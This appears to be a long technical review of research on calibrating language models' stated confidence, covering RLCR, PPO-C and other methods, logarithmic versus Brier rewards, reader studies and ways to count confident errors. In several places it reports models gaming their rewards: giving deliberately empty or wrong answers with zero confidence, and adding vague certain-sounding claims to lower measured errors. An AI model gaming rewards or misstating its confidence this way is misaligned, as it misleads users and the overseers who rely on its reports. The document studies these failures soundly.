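### Reward models that prefer confident answers

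A program can't check the answers to most of what people ask chatbots, so reinforcement learning from human feedback scores them with a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence.

In one experiment, researchers used pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models in which one answer of each pair is known to be better. They added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer, counting 7 to 10 as high and 0 to 3 as low. When the two answers were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, even if the answer was the worse one of its original pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models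 chose the worse answer far more often than they did without scores.

It is less clear how much this bias affects the models that learn from such scores. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and write that standard PPO made calibration worse. But in their results for Llama 3 8B, calibration mostly improved. Across six data sets, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine.

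A variant of the experiment gives better evidence because a quarter of its single-turn prompts requested a confidence score. Standard training included no such requests, so the reward model, which favors high scores, had no scores to evaluate. Llama 3 8B's ECE was higher with the variant than with standard training in nine of twelve cases. On TruthfulQA without reasoning, for example, it was 0.548 rather than 0.425.

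Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further so that it prefers high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The second, PPO-C, removes the confidence score from the answer, lets the reward model rate what remains, and then adjusts the rating:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the rating, $\Delta$ is a running average of past ratings and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one.

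On CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.173 after standard training, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. But its AUROC was 0.57 or less with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C, no better than the 0.59 it had before any reinforcement learning. So the two methods mostly lowered confidence on right and wrong answers alike. With PPO-M, Mistral 7B reached an ECE of 0.011 on science questions, but its AUROC was 0.51. Its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, much like that of Model B, the imaginary model that always states 70%.

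PPO-C shares a flaw with the plain distance score. Its reward is linear in $s$, so the best report is always 0 or 1. PPO-C also treats the reward model's rating as the truth, but it works for prompts with no answer key.

### Correctness minus the squared gap

Where an answer key exists, the reward can compare stated confidence with the truth directly. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

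$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. The total reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81. At 50%, they are 0.75 and −0.25.

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(p-q)^2$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero only if $q=p$, so for any given answer the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, and an answer with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09 if it states 30%. Stating 100% confidence in the second answer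 would lower its expected reward to −0.40.

The method fails without the reward for correctness. The expected reward for honest confidence would then be $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 for the 60% answer but 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way after RLVR had already made it accurate. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and ended with an accuracy of 0 and an ECE of 0.

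RLCR also rewards a model less than RLVR does for improving on questions that it nearly always gets wrong. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly rises from 5% to 10%, its expected reward rises by 0.05 under RLVR but only by 0.0075 under RLCR. Above 50%, the same improvement raises the expected reward more under RLCR.

### Why a logarithmic penalty can favour wrong answers

The logarithmic score, which Mielke and colleagues used to judge their calibrator, gives a penalty of $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, with no upper limit, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. This may make the logarithmic score well suited to discouraging confident errors.

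Honest confidence is still the best policy for any given answer, but the choice of answer goes wrong. With a reward of 1 for correctness, the expected reward for honest confidence is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This expected reward is 0 at $p=0$, falls to about −0.31 at $p=0.27$, and becomes positive only above roughly $p=0.65$. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving that answer has an expected reward of −0.19, while giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, has a reward of 0. A larger reward for correctness narrows the range of $p$ in which the wrong answer scores better, but cannot eliminate it, because the penalty has no upper limit. With the Brier score, a reward of 1 for correctness is just enough to eliminate it.

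Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, or it could answer −1 with a confidence of 0. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, it answered −1 nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but had an accuracy of 0. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

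However, the game's instructions described the escape route. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse, but it was somewhat less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%) and had a higher ECE (0.07 against 0.03). So the danger exists in theory, but how often it matters in practice depends on the task and probably on the model.

### What RLCR did to accuracy and calibration

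In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had too little information. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question (32 here) and compares each answer's reward with the average.

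For comparison, they trained the same base model with RLVR and asked it for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over six data sets that the models had not trained on:

| System | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new sets | ECE, new sets | AUROC, new sets |
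|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model's accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, which means that it stated confidence near 100% every time. Almost every wrong answer was therefore a high-confidence error, and it made these errors on about 37% of the questions. Damani and colleagues' four measures do not include a count of errors above a confidence threshold, so there is no matching figure for RLCR. Their charts show that the RLCR model often stated confidence between 40% and 80%, while the RLVR model almost always stated 90% or more.

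In one example, RLCR training made an error easier for the user to spot but didn't prevent it. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLVR model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence, after writing that the person was not well known in the field.

The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When the RLCR model skipped its written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. When the RLVR model had to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

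In mathematics, RLCR had less of an advantage. After training on 15,000 problems, it matched the classifier's ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR. But the classifier was better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR caught up when the researchers first trained the model on 500 analyses written with the help of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. However, this extra stage also led the model to find the right answer to many non-mathematical questions but then put a seemingly random number in the answer field, which lowered accuracy on new data sets to 43.8%. A prompt instruction against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, still slightly below the 50.9% RLCR reached without the extra stage.

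In four comparisons by Damani and colleagues, RLCR was 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points less accurate than RLVR on the questions it trains for. Two are the comparisons above, and the other two used HotpotQA with OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but four in the same direction hint that RLCR slightly lowers accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods which train accuracy and calibration together cannot fix overconfidence without noticeably lowering performance.

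The size of the benefit also varied between the other two models. OLMo-2-7B's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.23 and 0.36, so with RLCR it was still badly calibrated, even on the kind of question it had trained on.

### Confidence on new kinds of question

The average of 0.21 on new data sets hides large differences. These are the figures for the Qwen2.5-7B models trained on HotpotQA:

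| Data set | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | RLVR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

RLVR did better on CommonsenseQA only because it always claims near certainty and was right about 90% of the time on that test, as Damani and colleagues point out. RLCR's error there must be mostly underconfidence, since a model that is right 91% of the time has little room to be overconfident. Its average confidence was probably around 60%. On SimpleQA it was around 45%, although only 12% of the answers were right. So the model was less confident on the harder test, but its confidence fell far too little. GPT-3 had the same problem after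 Lin and colleagues trained it.

A model with the same accuracies that wrote 50% after every answer would have an average ECE of about 0.23 over the six sets, barely worse than RLCR's 0.21. Much of RLCR's improvement over RLVR in ECE could therefore come from no longer claiming certainty. The AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence that RLCR taught the model something that carries over, because a constant 50% would score 0.50.

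Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. With RLCR, the total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on new data sets, so the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers. With RLVR, the totals were further from 100%.

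### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic score and avoided the problem of deliberate errors. Their model first answers a question. In a separate step, it receives the question and the finished answer and writes a confidence from 0 to 10. Training rewards only this number, and the model cannot change its answer, so it cannot give a wrong one on purpose. To avoid infinite penalties, they keep the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 in the reward calculation.

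The drawback is that training cannot improve the answers, though it didn't make them worse either. Llama 3 8B answered 63.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly both before and after training, while its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers, often a strong method, gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.82.

A small network trained on the model's hidden states, much like Mielke and colleagues' calibrator, did about as well on TriviaQA. Across the five models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, this probe always had the lower ECE, while the model's own stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four cases. The difference between the two methods was clearer on new data sets:

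| Method (Llama 3 8B) | CommonsenseQA ECE | CommonsenseQA AUROC | MedQA ECE | MedQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.282 | 0.54 | 0.448 | 0.51 |
| Trained probe | 0.482 | 0.54 | 0.210 | 0.55 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.293 | 0.64 | 0.115 | 0.66 |

Training on trivia made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated on medical questions (MedQA), but on CommonsenseQA it improved only how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC of about 0.65 was far below the 0.86 on TriviaQA, so most of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not carry over.

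Damani and colleagues tested a similar idea with the Brier score. They started with a model already trained with RLVR and applied the reward only to its analysis and confidence. The model kept its accuracy and reached an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that RLVR leaves a model's outputs too uniform for it to be a good starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

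Supervised training is a simpler alternative. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, to imitate its own correct answers and to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an answer was right. They measure confidence as the probability of "Yes", or of the chosen label in classification tasks, so the model does not write a number. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88, and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.0%. Training on the solutions that come with GSM8K lowered the model's accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

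Xie and colleagues also had the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a set threshold. Before the training, it did so for 25% of trivia questions at a threshold of 0.1 and for 31% at 0.9, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Afterwards, the share ranged from 2% to 84%, so the threshold could be used to control how often the model looked up documents. But the training data covered all seven tasks in their evaluation, so these results cannot show whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks, where most of RLCR's problems occurred.

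### When the stated number does not move

A reward like RLCR's does not by itself guarantee accurate confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several runs that trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with such a reward, combining correctness with a Brier term. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised training from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning runs only lightly, so these results do not refute RLCR.

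*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence remains concentrated on a few values throughout reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only favour outputs the model tries. If a model writes 90% or 95% almost every time, training has few chances to reinforce 60% when that would earn a higher reward. The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. It trains the model to write suitable confidence after all of its answers, but to imitate the reasoning and the answer only when they are right. The model can then learn to give wrong answers low confidence without learning to produce them.

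Other methods change how the confidence is produced or scored. CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), reads it from the probabilities of two dedicated tokens, so training can adjust the value directly rather than through what the model writes. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods in mathematics and programming. But the model no longer writes out its confidence, so CREDO loses the appeal that verbalized confidence had for users who see only text. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps written confidence and has the model state it during the reasoning as well as at the end.

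*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly and uses that estimate as the target confidence for every answer sampled for the question. Because the target is a probability rather than a single right-or-wrong outcome, even the absolute difference between stated confidence and target gives sensible results. But wrong and right answers to the same question then have the same target, much as Lin and colleagues gave one label to a whole sub-task.

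### Errors at near certainty

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) is unusual in reporting errors at very high confidence. Its method trains the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers after reasoning, so this result is also about internal probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, models trained with ordinary GRPO were at least 99% confident in 60.6% to 68.5% of their wrong answers. With a Brier objective, the share was 0.3% to 1.2%.

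When the researchers replaced the Brier score with a linear one, confidence again drifted towards the extremes, as expected from a score based on plain distance. Changing the temperature after training, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, made the GRPO models' confidence less extreme but largely preserved the ranking of their answers by confidence. It could therefore improve calibration without making errors much easier to identify.

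The Brier score only weakly penalizes small exaggerations near the top of the scale. Under RLCR's formula, stating confidence $q$ when the chance of being right is $p$ lowers the reward by $(q-p)^2$ on average, so claiming 100% for an answer with a 95% chance of being right lowers it by only 0.0025. In a reinforcement learning run, random variation between samples could easily hide such a small difference. The logarithmic score penalizes the same exaggeration without limit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* reports one case consistent with this. When a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to verify solutions to GSM8K problems, its confidence moved to the extremes even with the Brier score. The logarithmic score reduced this and gave better results overall.

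## Confidence in long answers, and what readers make of it

A reward like RLCR's compares one answer with one stated confidence. But a short biography written by a chatbot contains a dozen claims, some nearly certain and some little better than guesses. A single percentage can't give the confidence in each claim, and the biography as a whole is neither right nor wrong.

Longer answers also tend to express doubt in phrases like "very likely", which have no fixed value, whereas a program can read "75%" directly. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a table from a 1990 study by Thomas Wallsten, in which "likely" means 75% and "possible" means 30%. The value for "likely" is 65.5% in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which combines several psychology studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. If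 answers above 70% count as confident, an answer marked "likely" is confident by the first value but not by the second.

### Calibrating a paragraph through its reader

Band and colleagues measure what a reader believes after reading the text. The reader asks for a paragraph $z$, later faces a question $x$ on the same subject, and makes a forecast $f(x,z)$, which gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is calibrated for this reader if the reader's probability for the most likely answer, used in place of the model's own confidence, meets the usual definition of calibration. For a reply with a single claim, this amounts to what Mielke and colleagues wanted from BlenderBot. Because the definition depends on the reader's forecast, the same text can be calibrated for one person and overconfident for another.

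Forecasts matter because people act on them. Suppose a doctor reads a model's case report and can either treat the most likely condition or order another test. Let the loss be 0 for treating the right condition, 1 for treating the wrong one, and 0.3 for the test. If the diagnosis has a chance $p$ of being right, the average loss from treating is $1-p$, so treating is better when $p$ is above 0.7. But if the report makes the doctor 90% sure of diagnoses that are right only 60% of the time, the doctor will treat, with an average loss of 0.4 instead of the test's 0.3. Band and colleagues build on a 2021 proof by Shengjia Zhao and others, which implies that a reader with calibrated forecasts can calculate these average losses correctly and that no other cut-off would do better.

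The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using TriviaQA questions reworded as requests for a paragraph. In the first stage, called summary distillation, the original model wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Anthropic's Claude 2 merged each set of eight into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. A claim in six of the eight might become "75% likely". The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these summaries so that it would express in one paragraph the uncertainty that otherwise shows only when it answers the same request many times.

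The second stage, decision-based reinforcement learning, rewards the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer $y$:

$$R=\ln f(x,z)_y$$

One test question asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, and the right answer is the silencer. The trained model gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. For a reader who adopts these numbers, the reward is $\ln 0.25$, or about −1.4. A comparison model, trained only to be accurate, wrote without hedging that he invented the Maxim machine gun. For a reader who believed it, that paragraph would score about −9.2, because Band and colleagues count probabilities below 0.0001 as 0.0001.

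Damani and colleagues showed that a logarithmic penalty can teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0. That strategy would not increase the reward here, because the reward depends on the probability the reader assigns to the right answer. Ruling out a wrong answer helps only if it raises that probability.

People read too slowly for reinforcement learning, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph and the other gives each a probability. Since it rates each answer separately, the probabilities can add up to more than 1, and Llama could then earn more by making every answer look likely. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward:

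$$\lambda\,\Bigl|1-\sum_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|$$

They prove that the combined reward is strictly proper for any $\lambda$ above 1, and they used 5.

### How well it worked, and for which readers

In most of the tests, Claude 2 played the reader. Its instructions were to ignore its own knowledge and base its forecast on the paragraph. For models that don't express confidence, Band and colleagues set the reader's confidence to 100%, so their ECE is simply the share of wrong answers. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

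| Test | Trained for accuracy only | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% / 0.367 | 61.0% / 0.166 | 64.7% / 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% / 0.404 | 57.4% / 0.163 | 60.1% / 0.116 |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 64.1% / 0.359 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 65.7% / 0.088 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% / 0.439 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 56.9% / 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% / 0.620 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 38.9% / 0.342 |
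| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% / 0.601 | 44.5% / 0.301 | 46.8% / 0.266 |

Some of this improvement was easy to get, because the comparison model never expresses doubt. But on TriviaQA the trained model's confidence covered a wide range and stayed close to its accuracy throughout, which it could not have done by hedging every claim equally. Band and colleagues found that just asking GPT-4 to put probabilities in its paragraphs helped much less, lowering its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.220 to 0.212. With eight example summaries in the prompt, its ECE was 0.119.

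Calibration was again poor on new material, in this case biomedical questions, where the ECE was 0.342. If all of this error was overconfidence, readers' average confidence was about 73%, compared with at most about 76% on TriviaQA. Accuracy was 26 points lower on the biomedical questions, so the wording had hardly become more cautious.

The result with human readers is close to the simulated one, but the readers were a selected group. Of 117 crowdworkers, 32 passed a first test, and 15 went on to the main task after a second, hour-long test. Band and colleagues later dropped five of them because their agreement with Claude fell below 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The instructions told readers to take the text literally and illustrated this with percentages. The check therefore shows that careful people can extract the intended numbers from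 the text, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary user would react to it. Even after this selection, the correlation between human and simulated confidence was only 0.63 for the fully trained model. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's confidence statements were fairly unambiguous, and they leave the interpretation of vaguer ones to future work.

Claude 2 split 500 biographies into claims, discarded the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. To determine how confident each claim was, it used the percentages stated in the text and interpreted phrases with Wallsten's table as a guide. The calibrated models were more accurate on the biographies than the model trained for accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this to the calibrated models making less precise claims that are still correct.

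A paragraph can also be inconsistent about its confidence. In a sample on tanagers (a family of birds), the trained model gives a 75% likelihood that they are brightly coloured and is "50% sure" that they are known for their song, but ends by saying it is certain that they are colourful songbirds. Several other samples also end with "I am certain" followed by a vague claim. If a checker counts such sentences as confident claims, a model can lower its error rate among confident claims by adding vague statements that are unlikely to be wrong.

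### What people infer from an explanation

Most chatbots don't state their confidence as a percentage. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested what people conclude from ordinary explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), before Steyvers's fine-tuning experiments with GPT-4.1-mini. In Experiment 1a, 41 people each saw 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with GPT-3.5's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The participants couldn't see the model's token probabilities, which the researchers used to measure its confidence.

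GPT-3.5's confidence had an ECE of 0.104, while readers' confidence had an ECE of 0.264, mostly because readers trusted the answers too much. Readers could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with the model's 0.75. So the model's probabilities contained information about its errors that its explanations did not convey.

In Experiment 2, the researchers instructed each model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or no reasons. Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording expressed more confidence. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them tell right from wrong answers. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones.

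Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They did not run this as a new experiment. Each reader had seen a randomly assigned style, and the researchers kept only the ratings where the style happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" fitted a model confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" fitted 0.65 to 0.75, and "sure" fitted anything higher. These are the results for all three models, where "matched" refers to the selected ratings:

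| Model and questions | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default | ECE: readers, matched | AUROC: model | AUROC: readers, default | AUROC: readers, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The matched figures look somewhat better than they should, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings used to calculate those figures. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.65, still better than with default explanations. Results were similar in a further experiment, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less confident.

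The choice of questions also affects the size of the readers' error. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spread the model's confidence fairly evenly, so many of the questions were hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions that readers saw. Readers' average confidence in it was at most about 80%, which would not have been too high on the larger sample. The selection made less difference for GPT-3.5, which got 63% of the full test and 55% of the selected questions right.

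On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose an answer themselves. Matched wording made them better calibrated but did not make their choices more accurate. They could recognize a doubtful answer but rarely knew a better one. When they overruled the models, they were right 33% of the time, while the models' answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A warning helps mainly if the reader can look the answer up or ask someone who knows.

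### Strong wording in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) counted how often strongly worded answers were wrong. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models about 7,500 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompt included ten examples, five of which expressed certainty, to show the models how to include a phrase such as "I think" in each answer.

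Three people per language rated GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted ratings of 6 and 7 as strong. For the Llama models, they trained classifiers to imitate each rater and took the majority vote. Among strongly worded answers, 15.22% of GPT-4o's were wrong, compared with 39.15% of Llama 70B's and 49.04% of Llama 8B's. The paper's formula for these rates, $p(\text{incorrect}\mid\text{strong})$, divides by the number of strongly worded answers, although its text describes them as fractions of all responses.

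These rates mean little without each model's overall error rate. The last column gives the share of strongly worded answers that people relied on in a separate experiment:

| Language | GPT-4o: all answers wrong | GPT-4o: strong answers wrong | Llama 8B: all answers wrong | Llama 8B: strong answers wrong | Reliance on strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 11.3% | 40.6% | 38.0% | 66.3% |
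| French | 23.7% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 62.7% | 54.5% |
| German | 22.2% | 15.4% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 61.9% |
| Japanese | 22.9% | 14.9% | 68.7% | 69.6% | 78.9% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers are wrong less often than its answers in general, so the wording carries some information. Llama 8B's strong wording carries almost none. Its 76.8% error rate in German reflects how few questions it could answer in that language, and answers with any other phrase would have been wrong about as often. The pooled figures for the Llama models also obscure the differences between languages. Even if Llama 70B had made no errors in Mandarin, the plain average of its five error rates would be above the pooled figure of 39.15%, so the pooled figure must give extra weight to English, where its error rate was lowest.

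To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They showed each person hard geography questions in English and in the other language, with only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". People chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied more on phrases of every strength, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more by convention, so they may take a hedge as a weaker sign of doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak.

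Rathi and colleagues multiply reliance by the error rate to estimate how often people would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The reliance data come from geography questions and the error rates from MMLU, so the estimate is only a rough guide. It also leaves out how often the model uses strong wording, which varies by language, so the higher figure doesn't show that Japanese users would rely on more false answers in total.

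### What a model's "very likely" is worth

Duan and colleagues tested whether the values people give to confidence phrases also fit the way models use them. They had models choose from a list of phrases, converted the phrases to numbers using their table of human values, and measured how well the numbers predicted which answers were right. The numbers did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and data set. The exception was GPT-4o on the GSM8K word problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 (chance is 0.5), so wrong answers tended to come with more confident phrases than right ones.

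Their method, VOCAL, learns a separate value for each phrase from a model's graded answers. If an answer contains several phrases, VOCAL averages their values, and it chooses the values that give the lowest average logarithmic penalty. If every answer had one phrase, the best value for "likely" would simply be the share of right answers among those that said "likely". An extra term keeps the values of similar phrases close together, because some phrases are rare. With the learned values, the AUROC on GSM8K rose to about 0.6. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on SciQ:

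| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

Duan and colleagues describe the difference as a misalignment between how people and models express uncertainty. But the fitted values come from whether the answers were right. They suggest that GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than its "very likely", the opposite of what a human reader would assume. They don't show how GPT-4o would interpret "very likely" in someone else's writing.

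The order of the values is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. A value of 0 for "likely" would mean that answers containing the word were never right, which is hard to believe for GPT-4o on science exam questions. The lowest value in the published comparison is exactly 0 and the highest is exactly 1, so the researchers may have rescaled the values to that range. Values learned from one model's answers worked reasonably well for other models on SciQ, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72, so different models seem to use these words in partly similar ways.

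### Before a worded answer counts as confident

Anyone counting confident errors in text must decide whether to treat plain statements as confident. Mielke and colleagues' annotators generally labelled a reply confident if it had no hedge, while Rathi and colleagues counted only answers with an explicit sign of certainty. Models rarely add such signs unless asked, and Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. A count that excludes plain statements would therefore miss most of the errors that sound confident to users.

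For a long answer, the classifier must also match each confidence phrase to the claim it qualifies, and it needs a rule for cases like the tanagers, where one paragraph states the same claim with two levels of confidence. If the count uses a numerical threshold, the result depends on the table that turns phrases into numbers. A table of the numbers people assign to the phrases should be used to estimate how confident an answer sounds to readers. A table like VOCAL's predicts whether the answer is right, so using it to decide which answers sound confident would hide errors that mislead people, such as a false answer containing "very likely".

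The labels themselves contain errors, which tend to involve the distinction that decides whether a wrong answer counts as a high-confidence error. Rathi and colleagues found that their raters disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong. Their classifiers agreed with human labels 78% of the time on average. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of its strongly worded answers and 40% of its moderately worded ones. If a fifth of the answers that a classifier labels strong are really moderate, the measured error rate for strong answers is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. The model would look much more overconfident than it is, and changing only the classifier could move its score by several points.

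## Three ways to count high-confidence errors

Once a researcher has decided which answers count as confident, the high-confidence errors are easy to count. But the count alone is hard to interpret, since 20 such errors in 50 answers is a much higher rate than 20 in 5,000. Researchers therefore divide the count by a total, but they disagree about which total to use.

Let $N$ be the number of questions, $C$ the number of confident answers, $W$ the number of wrong answers and $H$ the number of high-confidence errors. Three rates are in use:

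$$\text{error rate among confident answers}=\frac{H}{C}$$

$$\text{confident errors per question}=\frac{H}{N}$$

$$\text{confident share of errors}=\frac{H}{W}$$

The error rate among confident answers matters to a reader deciding whether to believe a confident answer. Confident errors per question matter to a chatbot operator who wants to know how many users the chatbot will mislead. The confident share of errors matters to someone who checks only the doubtful answers, because they will miss that share. For Model C, the imaginary model with three errors in 60 confident answers, the rates are 5%, 3% and 10%.

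Two identities connect them:

$$\frac{H}{N}=\frac{C}{N}\times\frac{H}{C}=\frac{W}{N}\times\frac{H}{W}$$

Confident errors per question can therefore fall because a model sounds confident less often, even if its confident answers are no more reliable. They can also fall because the model makes fewer errors overall, even if it is just as confident in those that remain.

### Recounting BlenderBot's confident errors

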